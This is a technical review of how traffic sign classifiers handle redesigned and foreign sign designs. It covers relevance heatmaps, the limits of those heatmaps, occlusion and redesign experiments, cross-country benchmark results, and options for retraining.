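A per-class table shows which redrawn signs a classifier gets wrong, but not which part of the drawing is responsible. Maletzky and colleagues suspect small details. They argue that people try to understand a pictogram, whereas a network only learns to tell a fixed set of pictograms apart, and meaningless details may be enough for that. They think this is the main reason their classifiers did so badly on other designs. Using heatmaps, they identified several candidate details, and fairly simple edits to the drawings could test each one.

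### Why one detail can be enough

Training lowers $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the share that the network gives the correct class. The slope of this quantity determines how hard a single image pushes the score $z_y$ of the correct class upwards:

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=1-p_y$$

With 24 classes, an untrained network gives each a share of about 1/24, so the push toward the correct class is about 0.96. Once that class's share reaches 0.99, the push is 0.01, roughly a hundred times weaker. If the rider on a motorcycle sign is enough to raise the share to 0.99, training does little to strengthen the weights that respond to the wheels or the fuel tank. The network still scores very well on familiar signs, so this weakness appears only on signs redesigned without the rider.

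The details that are enough to identify a sign depend on which other classes the classifier has to choose from. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* that only the digit 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from a 20 or 80 km/h sign. Relying on that digit is harmless, because it carries the sign's message and no redesign will drop it. It is riskier to rely on details, such as the rider, that happen to distinguish the training drawings but don't affect the message.

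A classifier can often recognize a sign from a small part of the image. Yang (2024), in *RED*, measured accuracy on GTSRB, the German benchmark, when the classifier saw only patches of each image. Accuracy was 48% when the patches covered 13% of the image, 84% at 26% and 95% at 40%. Guessing among the 43 classes would give about 2%.

### Sharing the score back to the pixels

To look for such details, Maletzky and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a network's score for a class among the pixels of the image. LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network computes its class scores layer by layer. Each layer consists of units called neurons. Neuron $i$ sends its output $a_i$, multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$, to neuron $j$ in the next layer, which adds up everything it receives.

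LRP then works backwards. The score of the predicted class is the total relevance, and each neuron's relevance $R_j$ goes to the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. The basic rule, which *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) gives in this form, is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At the input layer, each pixel has a relevance, which a heatmap shows as a colour.

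The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 30 and −29. The usual remedies are to add a small constant to the denominator or to give positive contributions more weight. Adding a constant of 0.1 would change the two values to 15 and −14.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance would be lost. Researchers often combine several variants of the rule in one network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that under some variants, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

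### What the heatmaps showed

Maletzky and colleagues used LRP settings that other researchers had recommended for image networks. For each class and design, they averaged the heatmaps of all the test images that the classifier got right. These are heatmaps of familiar signs. The table gives the three classes that bear most on the failures:

| Class | Trained on current Austrian | Trained on new Austrian | Trained on German |
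|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | The person, with the thin zebra crossing ignored | The bold zebra crossing | The zebra crossing |
| No trucks with trailers | A vertical pattern, where only a little of the truck is visible | A more horizontal pattern, where slightly more is visible | The front of the truck, which is visible in full |
| No motorcycles | The rider | The front wheel, as there is no rider | The rider |

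Relevance generally fell on the pictograms rather than on the background. The border seldom mattered, which makes sense because a circle or triangle does little to narrow down which of 24 classes a sign belongs to. It mattered more for "no cycles" and "cyclist crossing", where the pictograms are similar and the outer shape helps to distinguish the signs.

Sometimes the classifiers needed only part of a pictogram to recognize a sign. The wrong-way driver sign has one car at the top, two at the bottom and an arrow. None of the classifiers used the top car, and they barely used the arrow, apparently because no other class has two cars at the bottom.

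The accuracy scores on unseen designs fit some of these patterns better than others. The German classifier, with its relevance on the zebra crossing, got 98.4% of the new Austrian pedestrian crossing signs right and 85.5% of the current ones, where the stripes are barely visible. The drop fits the relevance pattern, but the 85.5% score suggests that the classifier also uses other parts of the sign. On motorcycle signs, it got 56.6% of the current Austrian designs right, which have a rider, and 1.6% of the new ones, which don't. The rider may well explain much of that difference, but it can't explain why the classifier misread over 40% of the signs that have one.

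When little of the truck was visible, the German classifier usually predicted "no trucks". This pattern explains less than it seems to. The German "no trucks" sign presumably also shows the front of a truck, so a missing front should count against both classes.

This last problem comes from LRP itself, which divides up the score of one class, while the classifier's answer depends on how the scores of different classes compare. Suppose the front of a truck adds 5 to the scores of both truck classes, and the trailer adds 2 only to the score of "no trucks with trailers". A heatmap for that class would mark the front most strongly, although only the trailer distinguishes the two classes.

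### Why a heatmap can't prove a cause

Maletzky and colleagues warn against concluding from heatmaps why a classifier fails, and say their explanations need further experiments. *Feature salience*, a more recent paper by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), gives stronger grounds for caution. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it was on half of each, and in a third there was none.

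The networks from the first set used the watermark to tell the two animals apart. When it no longer indicated the animal, their score on a standard 0-to-1 measure of this ability fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A good heatmap method should therefore highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for the others. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested, two of them variants of LRP, highlighted it for every network, including those trained only on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any information about the network.

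This matters most for the zebra crossings, where relevance falls on bold stripes but not on thin ones, a pattern that an edge filter would also produce. It also applies to a reassuring result from Zhao and colleagues, whose heatmaps of several strong networks highlight digits, shapes and the outlines of symbols, which are the boldest structures on a sign anyway.

The wrong-way sign is better evidence. An edge filter would presumably mark all three cars, but the heatmaps left out the top one, so they must reflect something the network learned. Dismissing the method altogether would go too far.

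A heatmap that highlights only the sign doesn't prove that the classifier is sound. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that it does in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using six matched versions of one rendered dataset. They found that the importance of the background can reflect complex properties of the training data and the task, and not only how well the network has learned.

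One way to check a heatmap is to delete the pixels it marks and see whether the classifier's confidence falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this for pictures of hand signs, and confidence fell about 2.6 times as fast as when random pixels were deleted. Random deletion is an easy standard to beat because it mostly removes scattered bits of background. Given the cat and dog results, deleting the pixels that an edge filter marks would be a fairer comparison.

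### Editing one part at a time

A tester can avoid these problems by changing the drawing itself and measuring the class's accuracy. One precedent is FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds from which researchers can remove individual body parts.

Take a redesign that removes the rider from a motorcycle sign and also turns the motorcycle round. The tester makes every combination of the two changes, starting from the old drawing, and puts each version into the same photographs with the same rain and blur. The accuracies here are invented:

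| Drawing | Rider | Direction | Accuracy of the old classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old official drawing | Yes | Old | 99% |
| Old drawing, turned round | Yes | New | 90% |
| Old drawing without rider | No | Old | 45% |
| Old drawing without rider, turned round | No | New | 32% |
| New official drawing | No | New | 29% |

Removing the rider lowers accuracy by 54 points when the motorcycle faces the old direction and 58 when it faces the new one. Turning the motorcycle round lowers it by 9 points with the rider and 13 without. Both changes together bring accuracy down to 32%, close to the 29% on the new official drawing, so line thickness and other differences explain little of the drop. If accuracy with both changes had been 85%, the tester would have to look for another cause of the low score on the official drawing.

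A drawing with $k$ changed parts has $2^k$ combinations of old and new parts, or 32 for five parts. When that is too many to test, it is enough to replace each part in the old drawing and restore each part in the new one, one at a time. Both tests help because a classifier may use either of two details. Removing one from the old drawing then doesn't lower accuracy, but restoring one to the new drawing brings accuracy back.

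Some changes can be made gradually: Maletzky and colleagues' truck could grow in steps from the small piece on the current Austrian sign to the full German vehicle, and the zebra stripes could thicken. A sudden jump in accuracy would show how much of the truck the classifier needs. A control, such as removing a piece of the same size from another part of the drawing, would help show whether the classifier is simply sensitive to any change.

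All this takes little compute because it requires no retraining. Each extra drawing would yield 500 images per run with the test photographs of Maletzky and colleagues. The edits establish a cause, but only for the classifier and photographs tested.

### Evidence from stickers

Bayzidi and colleagues came close to such a test by covering parts of signs with stickers. They trained 11 networks on GTSRB and studied five classes: the 30 km/h limit, give way, stop, no entry and the warning about children. Up to five stickers in random places, covering as much as a fifth of the sign, hardly reduced accuracy. Stickers over the most important parts did. The researchers also filmed real signs while driving towards them from 50 metres away:

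| Sign | Accuracy, clean sign | Accuracy, important parts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 97.9% | 0.7% |
| Children | 100% | 0.7% |
| Give way | 100% | 2.6% |
| No entry | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% |

The stop sign has both a word and an outline that no other GTSRB class shares, so distinctive features remain when part of it is covered. The children warning depends on a pictogram inside a triangle that many other signs share. It was also among the worst-recognized signs in the Austrian and German test, although covering a pictogram with a sticker is different from replacing it with a new one.

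Covering parts of a sign and measuring the effect identified the important parts better than heatmaps did in all five classes, though these heatmaps were of a simpler kind than LRP. The important parts were largely the same for different networks. Covering those found with one network reduced the average accuracy of all 11 to between 30% and 53%. This makes it more plausible that an edit that lowers one classifier's accuracy will also lower that of others.

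### Three designs that classifiers learned equally well

Maletzky and colleagues found little difference in how easily classifiers read the three designs when each classifier was tested on the design it had learned. The Li-Wang network's total accuracy differed by at most 0.21 points between designs, and by 0.30 points at the coarsest level. ResNet's scores were also nearly equal across the designs.

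They applied a t-test, which asks how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed. All the p-values were above 0.09, over the usual limit of 0.05, and they concluded that there was no significant difference. They also wrote that one must therefore accept that the averages are equal, which doesn't follow. Each average comes from three runs, and with so few, a t-test misses a lot. If the runs for a design vary with a standard deviation of $s$, the observed difference between two designs has to exceed

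$$2.78\times s\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\approx 2.3\,s$$

to count as significant. For an 80% chance of that happening, the true difference has to be about $3.1\,s$.

It would be better to decide beforehand what difference matters, say one percentage point, and check whether the confidence interval stays within that margin. If $s$ were 0.2 points (an invented value), the interval around the largest Li-Wang difference of 0.21 points would run from about −0.25 to 0.67. The designs would then count as equal to within a point, which is more useful than "not significant". That conclusion would still apply only to the same few photographs.

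Even where the totals are equal, results also differ slightly between classes. Both networks did better on the new Austrian pedestrian crossing sign than on the current one (99.3% against 97.4% for Li-Wang) and worse on the new motorcycle sign (97.0% against 98.8%). The bolder stripes seem to help, and the motorcycle without a rider looks more like a moped. These differences are much smaller than the losses on unseen designs.

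Maletzky and colleagues conclude that human readability should remain the main consideration in drawing signs, because networks can learn any of these designs. The only general rule they draw from the heatmaps is to keep the elements of a pictogram visible. Avoiding thin lines and very small patches was already a main aim of the new Austrian drawings, for the sake of human readers. (They didn't test human readers themselves.)

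### Redrawing signs against manipulation

In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) argue for designing signs partly for machines to read. Someone can deliberately alter an image or a sign to make a classifier misread it. Training classifiers on manipulated examples helps, but they still make many mistakes, so the researchers looked for signs that are harder to manipulate.

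The researchers took seven of the Austrian classes and made images with the method of Maletzky and colleagues. For each class, they collected five alternative pictograms from the internet, trained classifiers on each, and kept the pictogram that gave the best accuracy under manipulation. A program then adjusted the pictograms' colours step by step while training the classifier. The researchers left the signs' outer shapes unchanged because the shapes carry meaning.

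They did this once for faint changes to the whole image and once for small stickers. The results below are for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and in every row the classifier had trained on the design in question and on manipulated examples:

| Manipulation | Design | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes | Original | 87.8% | 49.3% |
| Faint changes | Redesigned | 93.5% | 74.4% |
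| Stickers | Original | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| Stickers | Redesigned | 97.1% | 83.9% |

The gains were large, and other networks showed similar ones. Most of the improvement came from the colours, but only when they were optimised. Random colours, or seven very different ones, gave worse results than changing the pictograms alone.

Shua and colleagues also tested whether people could read the signs. Each participant saw 14 images in one of the three designs and chose among the seven classes. Among the 108 people they analysed, average accuracy was 94% for the original design, 93% for the one optimised against stickers and 90% for the one optimised against faint changes. They call the four-point drop small, though statistically significant, but it means errors rose from 6% to 10%, which is a large increase for a road sign. The one-point drop was not significant, but as with the three Austrian and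 German designs, that doesn't show that the signs are equally readable.

The check was also easier than driving, because participants saw a key to the signs first and answered multiple-choice questions online. Shua and colleagues excluded another ten people for unusually low accuracy, which is reasonable if they weren't paying attention but not if they found the signs hard to read. Colour-blind people are a particular concern when a design relies mostly on colour, and Shua and colleagues suggest studying them in future.

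Yang fills the backgrounds of signs with coloured grids, using a different grid for each class. With patches covering 26% of the image, accuracy on GTSRB signs rose from 84% to 99%. The main experiments tested only classifiers, so it is unknown how well drivers would read the altered signs.

The case for such redesigns also depends on how serious the threat is. Using more than 14,000 signs in street photographs, Hingun (2023) found in *REAP* that manipulation with patches may be less dangerous than researchers had believed. Success in simple digital tests did not predict success under realistic conditions. Shua and colleagues tested manipulation only digitally, and they say their approach isn't ready for real roads.

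These gains are for classifiers trained on the new signs, but the classifiers in cars already on the road were trained without them. A country that adopted recoloured signs to protect classifiers from rare manipulation could therefore cause ordinary misreadings for years in cars that had read the old signs well. New colours could also conflict with the Vienna Convention.

Maletzky and colleagues therefore seem right to put human readers first. Designers could still give classifier performance a little weight while a design is only a proposal. For example, if people read two drawings of a motorcycle equally well, one with a rider and one without, a designer could test both on existing classifiers and choose the one they misclassify less often.

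## Testing across countries with real photographs

Photographs of foreign signs are much easier to get than photographs of a new design, because researchers have published labelled collections from at least ten countries. A tester can train a classifier on all but one country's photographs and test it on the remaining country's. The result is harder to interpret than that of the Austrian and German test, where only the pictograms changed.

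### What a lower score abroad can mean

Photographs from different countries often differ in the cameras used as well as in the sign designs. A carmaker's test fleet uses the same good camera everywhere. For *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, however, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues collected street photographs that members of the public had taken with dozens of makes of camera. They labelled every sign whose shorter side was larger than 10 pixels, and signs just above that size are hard to read in any country.

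Cropping also matters, because some datasets leave a margin around each sign and others cut close to its edge. Zhao and colleagues scaled each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then tested their ordinary networks on the central 224 pixels. This trims a sixteenth from each side, which removes part of the sign's border if the image has no margin.

The surroundings also change, and so do the labels, because two teams may separate similar classes differently. The mix of classes changes as well, which alone can shift total accuracy.

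These effects can be as large as that of a redesign. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on GTSRB, it got 99.9% of GTSRB's own test images right but only 77.1% of the signs in CATERED, the older rendered dataset. Both contain German signs in the same 43 classes. The loss of 23 points is about as large as the worst that the Li-Wang network suffered on an unseen design. (A driving simulator is an extreme case, and two sets of real photographs would probably differ less.)

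### Comparing redrawn classes with classes drawn alike

Some signs look the same in both countries. If accuracy falls on those too, the drawings can't be the reason, so they can serve as a control. The tester trains two classifiers, one without the foreign country's pictures and one with some of them, and tests both on the same foreign photographs. These figures are invented:

| Classes | Trained without the country | Trained with it | Gain |
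|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn alike in both countries | 94% | 98% | 4 points |
| Drawn differently | 72% | 97% | 25 points |

Training on the country's pictures teaches the second classifier its cameras, streets and labelling habits along with its drawings. The classes drawn alike gain 4 points from everything except the drawings. If $g_R$ is the mean gain of the redrawn classes and $g_S$ that of the classes drawn alike, the estimated effect of the drawings is

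$$g_R - g_S = 25 - 4 = 21 \text{ points}$$

Each class should count equally in these means, or differences in class frequencies will affect them again. The two training sets should also be the same size, so the tester has to remove one picture from other countries for each one they add from the new country.

The estimate assumes that the other changes affect both groups equally. But a poor camera may make a plain no-entry sign only slightly harder to recognize, and a sign showing a motorcycle with thin spokes much harder. It is therefore better to compare warnings with warnings and prohibitions with prohibitions, where the drawings allow it.

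Real photographs don't always provide a control. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery* that Polish warning signs have a yellow background and German ones a white background, so no Polish warning sign can serve as an unchanged control for a German classifier. The tester can instead edit the photographs, turning the yellow background white and leaving the pictogram, the light and the street unchanged. If accuracy recovers, the background caused the errors.

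Sorting hundreds of classes into the two groups by eye is slow. Wu and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each sign by eight attributes: its category, shape, three colours, symbol, text and language. They then counted how many attributes differed from those of the most similar German sign. This count would quickly identify the Polish warnings. But like the table of sign descriptions by Ngo and colleagues, it would miss most redrawn pictograms, because the symbol attribute only allows values such as "car", "bicycle" and "other".

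Differences between cameras are easier to control. Wu and colleagues used the Zenseact Open Dataset, a single driving dataset that covers Germany, Poland, Sweden and France, so they did not have to compare one research group's pictures with another's. They also searched for Mapillary pictures within 10 metres of each place where the test cars had taken a picture, and found at least one for more than 80% of the places. Many of these pairs should show the same physical sign photographed by two different cameras. A tester could run one classifier on both pictures to measure how much the camera and viewpoint matter, as long as nobody had replaced the sign in between.

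### One list of classes for many countries

TS-1M, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is the largest attempt so far to test across countries. The version of 18 November 2026 contains 1,267,558 images in 454 classes, with 1,033,947 for training and 233,611 for testing. About 975,000 are original pictures and about 293,000 are altered copies. Forty percent of the copies are rotated, scaled, shifted or flipped, another 40% have changed brightness or colour, and the rest have added blur or noise.

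The pictures come from published research datasets, collections on public platforms, government data and other websites. Each source had its own list of classes, so Zhao and colleagues compared the drawings and meanings of the signs and merged classes that meant the same thing. They kept classes separate if the number, direction, type of vehicle or function differed. For example, limits of 30 and 40 are separate classes, and so are "no parking" and "no stopping or standing". The merged list has 111 classes of restrictions, 91 of prohibitions, 124 of warnings, 127 of guidance signs and one for everything else.

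A benchmark for foreign signs needs this kind of merging. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), an early version of the paper by Ertler and colleagues, instead put signs with the same meaning but clearly different looks into different classes. With these labels, a classifier gets no credit for recognizing an American warning sign as the equivalent of a German one.

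But merging also hides the design. Suppose a class contains 900 pictures of one drawing and 100 of another, and a classifier gets 98% of the first and 20% of the second right. Its accuracy on the class is

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.902$$

and even a table of class results would show a respectable 90%. The second drawing has failed almost completely.

Ertler and colleagues kept both kinds of information. Their annotators matched every sign to one of thousands of template drawings from Wikimedia Commons, and the team stored each choice. They could then group the templates into classes and change the grouping later, as they did when they went from 313 classes in the early version to 400. Anyone who builds a test for foreign signs should record both a class and a drawing for each picture, because adding the drawing afterwards is very tedious.

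Sign classes can also hide differences in meaning. On a university campus in China, Zhao and colleagues drove a 1.4 km route and classified 34 signs with a CLIP model trained on TS-1M. The model classified a sign pointing to an underground car park as "parking". That was reasonable given the available classes, but a car relying on the label might treat the sign's location as a place to park. Merging signs across countries carries a similar risk when signs that look the same impose slightly different legal duties.

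Zhao and colleagues reviewed the list of all 454 classes by hand, but this doesn't mean that someone checked the label of every picture. If one source used a class name in an unusual way, all of its pictures in that class could be mislabeled, and every classifier trained on the other sources would appear to fail on them.

### What the held-out tests exclude

Zhao and colleagues chose ten datasets as targets and trained each of their 19 models separately for each one, which makes 190 training runs. For a target dataset $t$ from one country, the training images are

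$$D^{(-t)} = D \setminus (S_t \cup R_t)$$

where $D$ is the full training set, $S_t$ contains the training images that come from the target dataset and $R_t$ contains all other training images from the same region. Altered copies of excluded pictures go too. The researchers then test the model on the target's test images.

Excluding the whole target dataset from training avoids a weakness of the ordinary TS-1M test. The published rule for that test keeps an original picture and its altered copies on the same side of the split, but doesn't mention different pictures of the same physical sign. The Russian dataset RTSD, one of the ten targets, has 104,358 pictures of only 15,630 signs, according to Ertler and colleagues, so a random split would put many of these signs into both training and test.

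"Region" apparently means country, because the results table names one country for each regional target. A test on German signs therefore leaves pictures from Belgium, Poland and Slovenia in training, and those countries also follow the Vienna Convention. A test on American signs can leave Canadian ones in. The test shows whether a classifier trained on many designs can recognize one more, which may closely resemble some of the designs in training. To test an unfamiliar style, researchers would have to exclude whole families of designs, such as those of every country with yellow diamond warnings.

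The exclusion also depends on knowing where each picture comes from. This is simple for a national dataset but harder for pictures from websites, where a few German signs could remain unnoticed.

Mapillary's dataset is an exception among the ten because it is global. Mapillary planned to take a fifth of the pictures from each of Europe, Asia and North America, and the rest from the other continents. Zhao and colleagues excluded only this dataset from training, so the training data still included pictures from the same countries. This tests recognition on new photographs more than on new sign designs, although some of the dataset's countries probably appear in no other source.

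These exclusions don't affect what a model learned before training on TS-1M. All 19 models started from publicly available weights, and CLIP had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures that very likely included German road signs.

### Results for the ten targets

The table gives total accuracy for ResNet50, for ConvNeXt, the best of the networks trained on pictures alone, and for CLIP, the best overall.

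| Target dataset | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Germany (GTSRB) | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Russia | 93.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| China | 92.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Iran | 91.4% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| United States | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Turkey | 90.2% | 93.0% | 97.7% |
| Mapillary (global) | 85.0% | 87.1% | 90.6% |
| Slovenia | 85.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
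| Poland | 84.6% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Average, weighted by images | 89.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |

ResNet50 and ConvNeXt both score lowest on Poland and highest on Belgium. CLIP scores highest on Turkey and lowest on Mapillary's dataset. The averages weight each target by its number of test images, so they are lower than the unweighted means of the ten scores, which are about 90.3%, 92.5% and 95.0%.

The ranking of the countries doesn't match how foreign their signs look. ResNet50 did 8 points better on Chinese signs than on Polish ones, although Poland, unlike China, follows the Vienna Convention. The Chinese dataset may contain more of the easy classes. Ertler and colleagues report that only 45 of its 221 classes have more than 100 examples, so a few common signs could dominate the score.

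Mapillary's dataset is a similar case. It has the lowest CLIP score of the ten even though the test excludes none of its countries, which suggests that its pictures are hard. But the score could also be low because the dataset covers more designs than any of the others.

On German signs, the 15 models trained on pictures alone all scored between 94.1% and 95.0%. These networks differ widely in size and type, so their remaining errors probably have a common cause, such as a few drawings that don't resemble anything in training or a few classes that another source labelled differently. Germany may also use some signs that no other country in the collection uses. The published protocol doesn't remove classes left without training pictures, and a classifier can hardly be expected to recognise those.

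CLIP's lead is largest for Poland, where it beats ResNet50 by 12.6 points. Zhao and colleagues say the results are consistent with a benefit from learning images and text together, but note that the models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and method of adaptation. Architecture is unlikely to explain much of the lead, because the benchmark's Vision Transformer, which uses the same type of image network as CLIP, averages only 88.6%.

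Learning from pictures paired with text doesn't explain the Polish result either, because BLIP also learned that way and scored 86.2%, no better than ConvNeXt. The only other model above 90% was LLaVA, with 95.7%, and it uses an image network taken from CLIP. So the advantage seems to come from something in CLIP's own pretraining. CLIP might be better at recognizing symbols in general, or its pretraining data might have included many Polish signs. Only the first explanation would lead us to expect the same advantage on a redesigned sign, because no pretraining data contains a sign that doesn't exist yet.

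*Diagnostic Benchmark for Traffic Sign Recognition*, the project page for TS-1M, gives higher averages, 95.78% for CLIP and 93.53% for ConvNeXt, from an earlier cross-region test that used part of the ordinary test set. The November 2026 figures are the ones to cite because that version excludes each target's dataset and country from training.

### Why these scores exceed the Austrian and German ones

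The Li-Wang network correctly identified between 75% and 84% of the signs in an unseen design, and the TS-1M models average about 90%. The tests differ in at least three important ways, so the higher figure doesn't mean that redesigns have stopped being a problem.

Most of the difference probably comes from the training data. Each classifier in the Austrian and German test had learned only one drawing per class. A TS-1M model has usually learned several, and a new drawing only has to resemble one of them. The model also relies less on details specific to one drawing, since a detail that is missing from the Belgian version of a sign doesn't reliably identify the class.

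The classes differ as well. Maletzky and colleagues left out signs that would look the same in both designs, whereas a national dataset includes them, and many are common. Suppose a model reads 99% of the familiar drawings and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, and a quarter of the pictures show unfamiliar drawings (all invented). Its total accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.943$$

which is close to what the models scored on Germany. A TS-1M model could therefore be about as bad at unfamiliar drawings as the Austrian classifier was at German ones and still score 94%.

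Another difference is that Maletzky and colleagues deliberately made their images small and difficult, whereas TS-1M has ordinary photographs, which the models receive at 224 × 224 pixels or more. ResNet50 had also been trained beforehand on a large general picture collection. Sharper images barely helped the Austrian and German classifiers recognize unseen designs, so resolution is probably the least important of these differences.

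### Training on two countries

An older benchmark from some of the same researchers shows how much the training data matters. In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built the CRTS (cross-regional traffic sign) benchmark from 46 common classes in ten datasets. No single dataset covers all 46 classes, so they trained each model on two datasets that together do, and tested it on the other eight. A class may therefore have only one or two designs in the training data.

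They did this with two different pairs. The last column of the table shows ResNet50 in the TS-1M test on the same five sources:

| Target dataset | CRTS, trained on China and Slovenia | CRTS, trained on Russia and the United States | TS-1M, trained on everything but the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 74.4% | 68.1% | 95.1% |
| Iran | 67.8% | 65.2% | 91.4% |
| Germany | 60.0% | 65.4% | 94.9% |
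| Mapillary (global) | 45.5% | 56.8% | 85.0% |
| Turkey | 33.1% | 42.4% | 90.2% |

The two benchmarks have different lists of classes, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 20 to 57 points is too large to dismiss. Anyone who trains a model on signs from one or two countries can expect results similar to those in the first two columns.

It is less clear whether more images or more sign designs closed the gap, because TS-1M has more of both. The Chinese and Slovenian datasets have about 18,000 images between them and the Russian and American ones about 72,000, compared with up to a million in TS-1M. An experiment with the same number of images from two, five and ten countries would separate the two effects and help a manufacturer decide whether to collect more data at home or a little from many places.

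The lowest CRTS score was for American signs after training on Chinese and Slovenian ones. ResNet50 got 21.2% right, and TSCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to traffic signs, got 53.7%. The paper illustrates the visible differences between countries in this benchmark with "no overtaking" signs that look unique in China and the United States, and stop signs with local text in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia.

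After training on the first pair, ResNet50 averaged 51.9% over the eight targets and TSCLIP 77.0%, with each target weighted by its number of images. For the second pair, the paper gives averages of 65.2% and 81.4%, but these seem to be wrong. Applying the first pair's weights in the same column order reproduces them, although the columns for the second pair stand for different datasets. With the correct weights, ResNet50 averages 61.6% and TSCLIP 85.1%, which increases TSCLIP's advantage from 16.2 to 23.5 points.

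The target datasets don't all contain the same classes. The Iranian dataset has 26 of the 46 classes, the American one 27 and the Mapillary one 45. A low score may therefore reflect a harder set of classes, so ranking countries by these scores would be a mistake too.

### No class results across a border

Neither benchmark reports accuracy by class for the transfer tests. The TS-1M table gives one number per model and target, and omits the averages of precision and recall that the paper reports for its ordinary test.

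This leaves room for complete failures. If GTSRB's 43 classes were equally common and a model read 41 of them with 99% accuracy and the other two never, its total accuracy would be

$$\frac{41 \times 0.99}{43} = 0.944$$

or 94.4%, which happens to be ConvNeXt's score on German signs. An even loss of 5 or 6 points in every class would give the same total. In the Austrian and German test, the errors were concentrated in a few classes, and that is a reason to suspect the same here, but nobody can tell from the table. Since real classes are not equally common, even more than two rare ones could be at zero.

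No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a classifier on one country's signs and report its accuracy for each class on another's. Wu and colleagues come closest in their choice of countries, with Germany for training and Poland, Sweden and France as targets, but they studied only detection. Even if a detector finds every Swedish warning sign that has a vertical line where other countries use an exclamation mark, that doesn't show whether a classifier would identify the sign correctly.

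Filling this gap would take very little work. Zhao and colleagues have already trained the models, and a confusion matrix for each target needs only the predictions they used to compute the totals. Germany and Poland would be the most useful targets to start with. If the 15 models that agree so closely on German signs all fail on the same few classes, checking the drawings and labels for those classes would probably show why within an afternoon.

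## Retraining before the new signs reach the road

Designs for new signs are usually public well before the signs are on the road. Spain's reform went through public consultation, and the decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 465/2025* (2025), appeared in the official gazette two weeks before it took effect. The signs on the road change only gradually after that, so a manufacturer has time to retrain its classifier, but at first it has hardly any photographs of the new signs to train on.

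A carmaker has three main options. It can train one classifier on every sign design its cars may encounter, install a separate classifier for each country and switch between them by location, or update the existing classifier with images rendered from drawings of the new signs. Maletzky and colleagues recommend either of the first two for cars that cross borders. They expect a redesign to require an update, probably with rendered images.

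### Training on several designs at once

In a preliminary experiment, Maletzky and colleagues trained their two networks on the current Austrian and German designs together, and then on all three designs. The table compares the results with those of classifiers trained only on the design in question:

| Network | Trained on | Current Austrian | German | New Austrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li-Wang | Only the design tested | 98.89% | 98.85% | 98.68% |
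| Li-Wang | Current Austrian and German | 98.67% | 98.71% | 85.48% |
| Li-Wang | All three | 98.48% | 98.51% | 98.30% |
| ResNet | Only the design tested | 98.48% | 98.23% | 98.45% |
| ResNet | Current Austrian and German | 98.27% | 98.30% | 84.17% |
| ResNet | All three | 97.51% | 97.36% | 97.33% |

The Li-Wang network recognized 80.18% of the new Austrian signs when trained only on current Austrian signs, and 77.35% when trained only on German ones. Training on both raised this to 85.48%, but the network still made about 11 times as many mistakes on the new signs as on the familiar designs. Adding the new design to the training data raised accuracy on it to 98.30% and lowered the network's accuracy on each older design by only 0.2 points. ResNet lost more accuracy, with its error rate on German signs rising from 1.70% to 2.64%, so a manufacturer can't assume that adding a design will barely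 affect recognition of the older ones.

Overall accuracy rose from 80.18% to 85.48%, but accuracy on the new "children" sign fell sharply, which a comparison of the totals alone would miss. The classifier trained only on current Austrian signs recognized 59.4% of the new "children" signs. After training on German signs as well, it mistook 93.3% of them for cyclist crossings, so it recognized at most 6.7%. The German images apparently caused this mistake, since the classifier trained on German signs alone made it 95.3% of the time. The substituted German cyclist warning may have contributed.

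The other large confusions were familiar. The classifier assigned 57.8% of the signs against trucks with trailers to "no animal-drawn vehicles". It took 50.3% of the motorcycle signs for "no trucks" and 15.9% for "no mopeds". It also read 12.1% of the "no motor vehicles" signs as "no cycles or mopeds", which would let a car into a closed road, and 10.4% of the cyclist crossings as "slippery road". Together with the "children" signs, these confusions account for most of the errors:

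$$\frac{93.3+57.8+50.3+15.9+12.1+10.4}{24\times(100-85.48)}\approx 69\%$$

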